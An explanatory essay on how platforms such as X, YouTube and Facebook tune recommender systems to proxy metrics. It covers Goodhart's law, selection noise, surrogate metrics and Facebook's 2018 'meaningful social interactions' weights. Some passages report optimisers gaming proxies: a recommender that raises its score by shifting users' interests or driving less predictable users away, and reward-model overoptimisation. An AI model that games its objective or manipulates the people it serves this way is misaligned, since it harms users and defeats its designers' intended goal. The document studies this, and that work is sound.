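# Proxy metrics in platform tuning, and whose goal the tuning serves

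## How does a platform tune itself to a metric, and where in that process could a goal lie?

Platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and X hold far more videos and posts than anyone could look through, so each company runs a recommender system, which is software that picks a few items for each user and ranks them. Engineers regularly try changes to this software, measure how each change affects quantities such as clicks per user or minutes per day, and keep the change if the numbers improve. This cycle is the tuning loop, and a metric is any quantity that the platform records and compares in this loop.

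Most metrics stand in for something harder to measure. A video company, for example, counts clicks mainly as a sign that viewers found something worth watching. A metric that people use this way is a proxy, and what they say or believe they wanted from it is the intended goal. Pushing the proxy up can widen the gap between the two, and this widening is called drift. The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

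A platform that has drifted still moves steadily towards something, and it is not obvious whose goal that is. A goal could lie at several points in the tuning process, so this section starts with how that process works.

### One turn of the loop

The loop starts with a forecast. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how X's software, in the version published in 2025, builds the "For You" feed. Each time a user opens it, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. Machine-learning models then estimate how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. A formula turns the estimates into a single score:

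$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes estimating the probabilities from setting the weights. The probabilities are forecasts, which the platform can check against what users then do, while the weights are judgments about what each action is worth.

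X, then still called Twitter, published its formula in 2023. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, it was the first major social media platform to do so. In August 2026 it published the weights then in use. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for reporting it. These weights multiply probabilities, not counts. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score, the reply adds another 0.05, and the report subtracts about 0.023. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a small weight on them would barely affect the score.

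The encoded objective is a formula of this kind, which engineers build or train the ranking software to maximise. At YouTube it is a reward, a number computed from what happens during a viewing session. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly a hundred signals and combinations that could go into it, including watch time, survey answers and retention. A platform may have many encoded objectives at once. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes advertising systems as portfolios of dozens of models, each with its own target, such as clicks, views or conversions (purchases and the like).

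The software then ranks the posts, but the post with the highest score does not always come first. X's code multiplies by 0.75 the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and it moves similar posts apart, giving up a little total score for variety. The software also filters out posts that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag, and it mixes in advertisements.

Tuning begins when a person or program proposes a different model or different weights and the company runs an A/B test, giving the change to a random group of users and comparing them with users who did not get it. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) reports one such test at Meta. For more than a week, one group saw search suggestions from the existing model and another saw suggestions from a new one. The new model raised search volume by 0.23%, give or take 0.15 percentage points. Gains of this size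 are ordinary. At YouTube, the statistically significant gains that Wang and colleagues list for the site-wide metric range from 0.03% to 0.08% per change.

A launch review then decides whether the change goes to everyone. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the review at a gaming-community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase. The review considers results on stored data, A/B test results, code readiness, and guardrails, which are other metrics that a change must not harm by more than a set amount. At NetEase, a change that breaches a guardrail fails even if its main score is excellent. Meta was less strict with its new search model, which did worse on a guardrail because it made suggestions appear more slowly. Meta accepted the slowdown in exchange for more engagement. The people in the review determine how strictly a guardrail is applied.

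### What software does and what people do

Software has long done the ranking, while engineers thought up ways to improve it. YouTube, Meta and NetEase now all give some of the engineers' work to agents, programs built on large language models that write changes to the ranking code, train the new version and check its scores. Engineers still do part of this process themselves, and that part differs by company.

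| Step | YouTube | Meta | NetEase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing and coding a change | Software, from a person's initial idea | Software, with occasional steering by engineers | Software, in answer to a business request |
| Setting the score that candidates must beat | Partly software, which can rewrite the reward | Engineers | Set in advance in the request |
| Choosing what enters the A/B test | Software | Engineers | Engineers |
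| Final review | People | People | People |

At Meta, the agents completed 1,097 candidate changes in a month and kept 325 of them, and engineers then reviewed one model that combined the kept changes. People make relatively few of the decisions, mainly choosing the objective and deciding whether to launch.

The choice of objective can go wrong early. Meta's first agents were meant to improve a score for predicting clicks on stored data, and they did. But the score gave too much weight to obvious predictions, such as clicks by people who were already heading for a particular page, and the gains did not reliably carry over to live users. Engineers replaced it with a weighted blend of click prediction (0.3) and prediction of later engagement (0.7). A score on stored data is therefore a proxy for a live metric, which is itself a proxy for whatever the company or its users want.

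Wang and colleagues write the layers down as two nested problems:

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\theta, \Phi), \qquad \Phi^* = \arg\max_\Phi \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi))$$

In the inner problem, training finds the model settings $\theta$ that minimise error on a proxy, given a configuration $\Phi$ that includes the definition of the reward. In the outer problem, the tuning loop looks for the configuration whose trained model does best on $\mathcal{M}$, the "north star" metrics that YouTube measures on live users, within limits on cost. YouTube's agents work on both levels. They added a factor to the reward, a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with the site, and the result beat the engineers' formula in live tests. The agents could change what the ranking model learned to maximise, but the standard for judging those changes stayed fixed. Their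 instructions listed the live metrics in order of importance and included a guardrail that capped the rise of another metric at 1%.

### Three videos and four places for a goal

In an invented example, a platform has three videos and can show each viewer only one. Each video's expected minutes are the chance that the viewer clicks on it multiplied by the minutes watched after a click.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes | User rating (out of 5) |
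|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 6 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| C | 12% | 9 | 1.08 | 2.5 |

B wins on clicks, C on expected minutes and A on ratings. C keeps promising an answer and gives a poor one at the end. If the formula combines clicks and minutes, B ranks above C when a click counts for at least about 4.3 minutes of viewing. No such combination can put A first, because C beats it on both measures. A can come first only if the formula includes ratings or something like them.

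Suppose the company's executives say that people should see videos they are glad to have watched. That is the intended goal, and it favours A. The ranking software maximises clicks and shows everyone B. An engineer proposes ranking by expected minutes instead, and the company tests the idea on two groups of 1,000 viewers. The group that sees B produces 300 clicks and 300 minutes, while the group that sees C produces 120 clicks and 1,080 minutes. At the launch review, the company keeps whichever version yields more minutes, so it keeps the one that shows C. A version that showed A would have produced 600 minutes and lost to C, even though A fits the intended goal.

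Minutes are the operative goal here, the aim that decides what an organisation does in practice, whatever it officially says. Up to the launch, the encoded objective was clicks. Meanwhile, video makers have noticed how often people click on B and copied its thumbnail, and the site is filling with videos that people abandon after a minute. Neither the executives nor the reviewers wanted that, and the formula contains no term for it. It is a by-product, an effect that the loop regularly produces but does not steer towards. Although nobody has lied or made an arithmetical mistake, what executives say they want, what decides launches, what the software maximises and what the system brings about are now four different things.

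A guardrail can also keep B on top when neither the executives nor the main launch metric favours it. If the company forbids any change that cuts clicks by more than 10%, C's version fails because it cuts them by 60%. An outsider who inferred the company's aim from its behaviour would then guess that the aim was clicks.

*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, recounts that Mark Zuckerberg presented a 2018 change to Facebook's feed as serving users' "happiness and health", and that he denied before Congress that more time on the feed had ever been the goal. Yet the company's financial disclosures warned investors that lower engagement could seriously harm revenue. The warning establishes a motive but doesn't prove that launch reviews were based on engagement. An internal presentation from May 2018 describes a likely by-product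 of the ranking. Its author argued that good ranking had left almost no downside to befriending people one cares little about, since their posts seldom appear, and had thereby changed what it means to add a friend. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

Outsiders can see some of the four places more clearly than others. Executives speak in public, and X's ranking weights are now public, though Bekavac and Mayer found weights, thresholds and experiment settings missing from the 2025 release. Companies mostly keep launch criteria private, and insiders' descriptions of them can be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues call the top-level target a measure of long-term user satisfaction in one passage and refer to "north star business metrics" in others. These may coincide, but their formulas treat the two as one from the start.

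### A fixed auction and a retuned marketplace

Many systems turn individual choices into results that no participant planned. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, suggest that markets, auctions and online recommenders may all be "social machines", whose human participants pursue their own ends and need not know what the whole system is doing. People on eBay, for example, set a price just by bidding.

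For the question of goals, an auction with fixed rules differs from a marketplace that its owner retunes every week. Suppose the highest bidder wins the auction and pays the second-highest bid. Bids and prices vary from day to day, but the rule stays the same even if sellers do badly. In the retuned marketplace, the platform measures the results, changes its ranking rule in response, and measures again. Cristianini and Scantamburlo discuss a 2013 proposal by the publisher and investor Tim O'Reilly to regulate society by feedback. His proposal has the same ingredients: a clear outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is happening, and adjustment of the rules.

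X's feed is a marketplace that gets retuned, with posts competing for attention. In July 2026 Nikita Bier of X announced a change because the ranking lacked data on mutual follows and users' friends were showing up less in their replies, according to his post quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the code now raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. Other weights change too. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the X user Peter Mick tracked the penalty for a predicted "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 through four changes to −55.72 in early December. By his figures the weight of a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes shrank from about 86 to 79. This is one user's reading of public code, and the code does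 not show which results, if any, prompted each change.

People can also rewrite an auction's rules, but they do so from outside, and the auction can run without their ever doing it. In the retuned marketplace, rewriting the rules is part of normal operation. This requires a standard for which results count as better, which the platform applies each time it retunes, and raises the question of whose standard it is.

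The goal could be the firm's. Executives chose the metric, managers run the launch reviews, and they could change either. Some philosophers go further and count a company as a group agent, an organisation with aims and beliefs of its own. The goal could instead lie in the metric or in the loop built around it. On this view, people adopted the metric for a purpose, but the metric and the loop that raises it now direct the platform. Or the goal may be no one's. Many people each do a sensible job, and together they move the platform in a direction that no person or thing is aiming at. In the case of the three videos, C would then rank first because managers chose minutes over ratings, because the minutes metric itself directed the platform there, or because the process happened to end there.

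## Why does pushing up a proxy pull it away from what it stood for?

The platform with three videos had a sensible reason to count minutes, because people usually spend longer on videos they are glad to have watched. But when it ranked videos by minutes, the top video was one that kept viewers waiting for an answer. The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

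*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ways that the link between a proxy and its goal can collapse. Their remedies differ. For example, more data fixes much of the regressional kind but does little about the adversarial kind.

### Four ways the link can break

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a metric equals the goal plus some error, choosing the highest readings selects partly for the goal and partly for the error. A company that runs hundreds of A/B tests and launches the winners will launch some changes that won only because of which users happened to be in the test group, and the gains from those changes will shrink after launch. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because no metric is exact.

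Extremal Goodhart occurs when a platform pushes a metric beyond the range in which anyone checked it against the goal. In an invented example, viewers in sessions of 5 to 40 minutes give higher ratings the longer they stay. The company then adds autoplay and gets three-hour sessions, many from people who have fallen asleep. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart to the step from interpolation to extrapolation. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the relationship between metric and goal changes abruptly.

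In causal Goodhart, the platform's own action changes how the metric relates to the goal. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One participant gave the example of a team that finds, in past experiments, that engagement at seven days predicts engagement at 60 days, and then sends users a notification every seven days. Seven-day engagement rises, but it no longer shows whether people have a lasting interest. The same can happen when the metric and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which may be both longer and better, although padding an answer does not improve it.

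Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. The social scientist Donald Campbell observed that the more heavily people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The video makers who copied B's thumbnail were responding to a ranking based on clicks. Facebook's ranking has included terms that push down clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to carry ads. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of these terms for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most metrics, with impressions up by around 0.4%, but after two years it was less active than other users.

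### Picking the best of 100 changes

To calculate the loss from noise alone, suppose each proposed change has a true value $V$ and a metric reading $M = V + e$, where the noise $e$ is independent of $V$. Across changes, $V$ and $e$ are normally distributed with mean zero and variances of 1 and 3. The readings therefore have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

The best of 100 normal draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning change reads about 5.0. Only a quarter of the variance in readings comes from real differences between changes, so the expected true value is a quarter of the reading:

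$$E[V \mid M] = \frac{1}{1+3}\,M = \frac{M}{4}$$

The company reads a gain of 5.0 and gets about 1.25. Testing more changes widens the gap:

| Changes tested | Winner's reading | Winner's expected true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

This is a mild form of drift. The expected value keeps rising with the reading, so a company that tests more changes still does better on average. A particular winner may still do harm. With 100 changes, there is about an 8% chance that the winner's true value is below zero. A company that could see true values would get 2.5 from its best change, so noise halves the possible gain. *Embedded Agency* recommends Bayes' rule for this variant, which here means dividing every reading by four. That corrects the forecast without changing which proposal wins. A bigger test also helps if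 the noise comes from having too few users.

The result depends on the noise being normal, because normal distributions rarely produce extreme errors. Suppose a logging fault adds 50 to the reading of one change in the batch. That change wins whatever its real value, so on average the winner brings no improvement. Testing more changes makes such a fault more likely, and can therefore lower the expected result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a general version. With normal errors the effect is very weak, but if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the goal falls as the metric rises among the top readings. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation first stops helping and then lowers the expected goal as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

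### When the gain turns into a loss

A reversal can also happen without noise. Let a product have some usefulness $u$ and some compulsion $c$, meaning whatever keeps people going when they would rather stop. The two compete for the same design effort and screen space, so suppose $u^2 + c^2 = 1$. Compulsion is good at keeping people on the site, so it counts double in the metric, $u + 2c$. The value to users is $u - c$.

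| Usefulness, compulsion | Metric ($u + 2c$) | Value ($u - c$) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | 0.2 |
| (0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | −0.45 |

The design in the last row has the highest metric that the budget allows. Every step towards it raises the metric and lowers the value, and the users end up worse off than if they had no product. (The calculation treats value as a single number, although someone may want one more video tonight and regret it tomorrow.)

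A larger test would not help, since the metric already measures exactly what it is meant to measure. Dividing the readings by four would not help either. The gap between metric and value is $(u + 2c) - (u - c) = 3c$, which grows with compulsion, so a platform that pushes up the metric also widens the gap. The error here depends on the design, whereas in the selection case it did not. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the possible outcomes without assuming independent errors, so its definitions allow for cases like this one.

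A company could still have good reasons to trust such a metric. Suppose the product is at (0.8, 0.6) and engineers make it load faster, which raises both $u$ and $c$ by 10%. The metric goes from 2 to 2.2 and the value from 0.2 to 0.22. If all past changes were of this kind, metric and value would have risen together every time. The company could not tell from that record what would happen when the easy improvements ran out and engineers started trading usefulness for compulsion.

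A metric can also go wrong by rewarding a step on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple system that must pass through an intermediate state to reach a large but infrequent reward. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the intermediate state, the policy with the highest average score stays there permanently. A job site might have a similar problem if it counted each visit as a twentieth of a hire. A hire happens once and ends the visits, but someone who never finds a job can keep visiting and adding to the score.

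### Paying people by the metric

Economists found the same trade-off in pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity and teaching students to write and speak well. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when a job has several parts, incentive pay affects how workers divide their attention among them as well as how hard they work.

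In their model, an employee chooses how much effort $t$ to put into each task, at a personal cost $C(t)$. The employer receives a benefit $B(t)$ but can pay only for what it observes, which is $\mu(t)$ plus random error. With pay rates $\alpha$, the best contract solves

$$\max_{t,\alpha}\; B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\,\alpha^{\top}\Sigma\,\alpha \quad \text{where } t \text{ maximises } \alpha^{\top}\mu(t) - C(t)$$

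Here $r$ is the employee's aversion to risk and $\Sigma$ describes the measurement errors. The benefit $B$ appears in the employer's problem but not in the employee's. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that incentives for a task become less desirable the harder it is to measure other tasks that compete for the same attention. A fixed wage may be the best contract even when one of the tasks has an excellent measure.

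Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that contracts based on something other than the employer's real objective generally fall short of the ideal, even if employees don't mind risk. The metric $u + 2c$ illustrates this. If a product team's cost of effort is $\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + c^2)$ and the company pays a bonus $b$ for each point of the metric, the team chooses $u = b$ and $c = 2b$. The value to users is then $-b$, so the best bonus is zero. If compulsion instead neither helped nor harmed users, the value would be just $u$, and the best bonus would be 0.2, compared with 1 if the metric recorded only usefulness. The company has to weaken the incentive because most of the effort it buys goes into compulsion, which has no value in this case.

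Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and someone else does the rest. A platform could have one team raise minutes and another, on fixed pay, look after quality. This works less well when both teams change the same ranking formula, because the minutes team's changes can undo the quality team's work. *The Value of Non Value Maximizing Managers* (2026) proposes that a company can keep strong incentives for the well-measured activity if it appoints a manager who personally cares more than its investors do about the badly measured one. This works only while the manager keeps caring, and some managers come to treat the measure as the goal.

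### Leaving something out of the metric

The metric in the reversal case rewarded a harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a proxy can also diverge from its goal just by omitting something good. In one example, a recommender's designer cares about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

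Suppose the recommender starts at 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, for a total of 16. As the software shifts resources towards the two attributes in the proxy, the total first rises, peaking at 20 when all four stand at 5. Someone who checked only these early results would conclude that the proxy worked. If the software keeps raising the proxy, it reaches its maximum when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. By then the total has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

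Their main theorem says when the loss can be as large as one likes. It assumes that value rises with every attribute, so compulsion has to enter as its opposite, say the ease of stopping. Two conditions matter:

- For any level of value, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Roughly, if anyone keeps changing the world in one direction, the result eventually becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
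- At least one attribute that the proxy omits can fall far enough. If diversity has a floor that users could live with, the damage may stop there.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives value below any given level, whichever optimisation method the software uses. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the first condition holds. The theorem applies to optimisation that never stops, so a platform that revises its metric after a few rounds may keep value rising.

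Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that revising the proxy can work. Each round improves outcomes if people update the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and if the software doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between updates. The speed of tuning is therefore important, because a proxy that is safe with monthly revisions might not be safe if software makes a thousand changes in that month. People must also remain able to change the proxy.

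### How the loop changes its users

The videos that people see can affect what they want to watch next and whether they come back, so tuning a platform can also change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own input data. A recommender built to predict clicks can score better because it gets better at predicting, or because its users become easier to predict. Users can become easier to predict because their interests change or because the less predictable ones leave.

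Average clicks per user can rise because people leave, even if nobody clicks more. Imagine 1,000 casual users who each have a 10% chance of clicking on an angry post and 1,000 enthusiasts who each have a 30% chance. Showing everyone one such post gets 400 clicks, or 0.20 per user. Half of the casual users then get fed up and leave. The next post gets only 350 clicks, but there are now 1,500 users, so the average rises to 0.23. If an analyst still counted the people who left, the average would fall to 0.175. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments contain too many highly active users and may miss inactive ones.

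Krueger and colleagues built a toy news site to see whether tuning makes such shifts worse. Seeing an article at the top always increases a user's interest in similar articles, and users become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them. A small neural network picks the articles and learns from the clicks. In some runs the researchers added a small automated tuning loop, which trained 20 versions of the network side by side, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth every ten steps, and randomly varied their settings. The loop raised accuracy faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the user base changed more quickly. After a few hundred steps the site typically had only one type of user left.

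The site's users would have changed even without the outer loop, because the researchers built that effect into the simulation. The experiment therefore isn't evidence about how much real platforms change people, but it does show that tuning can speed up the change. The extra drift appeared only in versions that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

A still simpler test isolates the reason. A program chooses at each step between two actions and is meant to maximize only its immediate reward. "Cooperating" lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. Ordinary training taught the program not to cooperate. When an outer loop compared many versions and copied the higher-scoring ones, the program often learned to cooperate under the same reward, because versions that had cooperated earlier scored better. Adding a tuning loop can therefore change what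 a system works towards even when its encoded objective stays the same.

### When can a proxy be trusted?

Medical researchers have long used proxies because some outcomes take years to observe. A cancer trial may use tumour size in place of survival, for example. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for such substitutes in 1989. If $W$ records who got the treatment, $S$ is the short-term measure and $Y$ is the long-term outcome, then $S$ is a valid surrogate when

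$$Y \perp W \mid S$$

In words, once we know $S$, knowing whether someone got the treatment doesn't help us predict $Y$ any better. The notifications sent every seven days don't meet this condition. Take two users who are equally active in the first week, one because she likes the site and the other because it sent him a reminder. Their prospects at 60 days probably differ, so knowing who got the treatment helps us predict $Y$ even when $S$ is the same.

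One measure seldom captures everything that a treatment does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several into a prediction of the long-term outcome. If the outcome is independent of the treatment once all these measures are accounted for, the treatment's effect on the index equals its effect on the outcome. In a test on a job-training programme in California, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than when using the nine years of results directly.

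The relationship between the index's measures and the outcome must also be causal and still hold in the new setting. Platforms have particular trouble meeting Prentice's condition because a change to a ranking formula is usually permanent. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the change keeps affecting people after the test ends, and that a week of data cannot include those later effects.

#### Why comparing users is not enough

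Much of a platform's data comes from comparing users with one another, and such comparisons can mislead badly. Suppose people with plenty of free time watch 60 minutes a day, and 90% still use the site after six months. People with little free time watch 10 minutes, and 50% stay. Across users, each extra minute goes with 0.8 percentage points more retention. If autoplay adds ten minutes to everyone's day, this correlation predicts an eight-point rise in retention. But free time explains both the minutes and the retention, and autoplay gives nobody more free time. The true effect could be zero, or negative if people dislike autoplay.

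Free time is one of the confounders that worried the experts at the workshop. Sigerson and colleagues also cite a 21-month experiment with the amount of advertising on Pandora, a music service. Methods that compared users, including some with elaborate statistical controls, often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

#### Learning from past experiments

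A better approach is to compare changes. The company looks at many past A/B tests and asks whether the changes that raised the proxy also raised the long-term metric. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 tests of a recommender. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

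$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{alignment}}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

Alignment is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term metric. Noise is the error variance of the test, and signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across changes. The selection case above had perfect alignment and three times as much noise as signal, so its quality was $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ and the company got half of the possible gain.

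The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose that in a small test, survey ratings have an alignment of 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, while clicks have an alignment of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.44. Clicks are the better proxy, with a quality of 0.50 against 0.30 for ratings. In a test with 16 times as many users, both noise-to-signal ratios fall to a sixteenth, and ratings are better, at 0.73 against 0.59. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) finds the same trade-off in real data, where the proxies that respond most readily in the short term tend to be worse at detecting movements in the long-term goal. A company that runs many small tests thus has a good statistical reason to prefer clicks, even if it knows ratings are closer to what it wants.

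Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how Netflix can combine a proxy with the long-term metric when it observes both. The weight should shift towards the long-term metric as tests get larger. Chou also finds that a stricter threshold for launching a change puts more weight on precise metrics, possibly at the expense of better-aligned ones. So a company that demands stronger statistical evidence may unintentionally rely more on a less aligned proxy.

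A test group that happens to contain more eager shoppers will show more clicks and more purchases even when the change being tested did nothing. When analysts compare experiments, this shared error makes clicks look like a better proxy than they are, so analysts often subtract it. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, tested this practice on 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando, with 69 candidate proxies. Provenzano measured the proxy on one random half of the customers and the long-term metric on the other half, so that the two measurements shared no error. Ranking the candidates by shared error gave a similar order to ranking them by this cleaner comparison, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on these experiments, removing all of the shared error made the ranking worse.

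So at Zalando the correlation across customers was a useful hint about which proxy to choose, although it couldn't establish that raising the proxy would raise the long-term metric. At other companies the correlation may be misleading. Clickbait can raise clicks and lower purchases even if the customers who click most also buy most. The shared error then moves clicks and purchases in the same direction, while the clickbait itself moves them in opposite directions. Provenzano's data also provide little to check a proxy against, because only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on Zalando's long-term metric reflected real differences between changes, compared with 25% in the selection case above.

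#### How often the sign flips

Most experts at the workshop thought that a change that looks good in a short test rarely turns out to be harmful in a long one. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 A/B tests at Netflix and found that conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time. Agreement was lower among tests with a significant gain at day 63, which matter most for launches. The 14-day data identified only 65% to 79% of them. When a company overlooks a good change, it loses the benefit, but this is different from a short-term gain turning into long-term harm.

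According to the workshop, reversals are more common for changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive efforts to raise revenue in games, and some pricing tests. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. In another test, Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. People put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that judged either test by its early numbers could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

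The experts' overall view deserves some weight, since they have seen many unpublished tests. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies run few long experiments, and they tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, so the tests that do run long may not be typical.

These studies also judge a proxy by how well it predicts a business outcome. The workshop's standard problem was to forecast daily active users six months ahead from a week of engagement. Prentice's criterion can show that a weekly metric is a valid surrogate for that number, but not whether the number is worth raising. In the reversal case, compulsion might keep people coming back for six months, as it keeps them watching for a week. A weekly metric could then predict retention perfectly, pass every test in this literature, and still lead the platform to choose the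 design with a value of −0.45.

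## What happened when Facebook tuned for "meaningful social interactions"?

In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around its own metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI). Outsiders know the case well because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress a large set of internal documents in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz broke the story in the Wall Street Journal that September (*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*), and Metz added dates and details for CNN a month later (*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*).

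### Why Facebook built the metric

Through 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less. They also kept writing fewer original posts, a years-long decline that no intervention had stopped. Staff feared that users might eventually leave Facebook, according to memos Hagey and Horwitz read. Staff never worked out the cause, though they came to suspect that video and other professional content contributed.

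In November the News Feed team made meaningful interactions its goal, which left it little more than a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. The team surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts had been given extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights drew on both sources, so they reflected what gets people to post as well as what people value.

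Metz gives the weights for the first half of 2018 from an internal note of 21 December 2017:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give an RSVP 30 points but otherwise agree. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

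Mosseri (2018) announced the change publicly on 11 January 2018 in *Bringing People Closer Together*, promising more posts from friends and family, more "back-and-forth discussion" and less content from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg cited research finding that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. Mosseri's announcement did not mention that comments and likes were already falling. In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

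### How the formula could favour quarrels

The formula contained no term for anger, and a hostile comment earned the same 30 points as a kind one. Metz quotes Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society, who noted that the document on the weights did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

In an invented example, one user posts a recipe, another posts a jibe about an election, and 1,000 people see each post.

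| Post | Likes | Angry reactions | Long comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 100 | 0 | 5 | 250 |
| Jibe | 10 | 20 | 30 | 1,010 |

Ten times as many people liked the recipe, but the jibe scores four times as high, with 900 of its points coming from comments. The ranking software uses forecasts of these actions, so it would tend to put the jibe first. The discount for strangers may not change that. If strangers wrote everything under the jibe and friends wrote everything under the recipe, the jibe would still outscore the recipe, with 303 points.

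Posts from publishers and politicians scored mainly through the interactions they prompted among friends. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, quotes an internal document on how this worked. Because Facebook wanted friends to interact, the metric gave no value to a reader's own like on a newspaper's post. It counted whether the reader would reshare the post and whether friends would then comment on it, react to it and reshare it in turn. The software predicted this "downstream MSI" and ranked posts higher when the prediction was high.

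Suppose comments and likes on a reshare counted toward the original article's score at the ordinary rates of 30 points for a long comment and 1 for a like. An article with a 2% chance of being reshared, whose reshares each draw ten long comments, would gain 0.02 × 10 × 30 = 6 points per reader. An article with a 20% chance of being reshared, whose reshares each draw two likes, would gain 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4 points. The team's polling had found that many users cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

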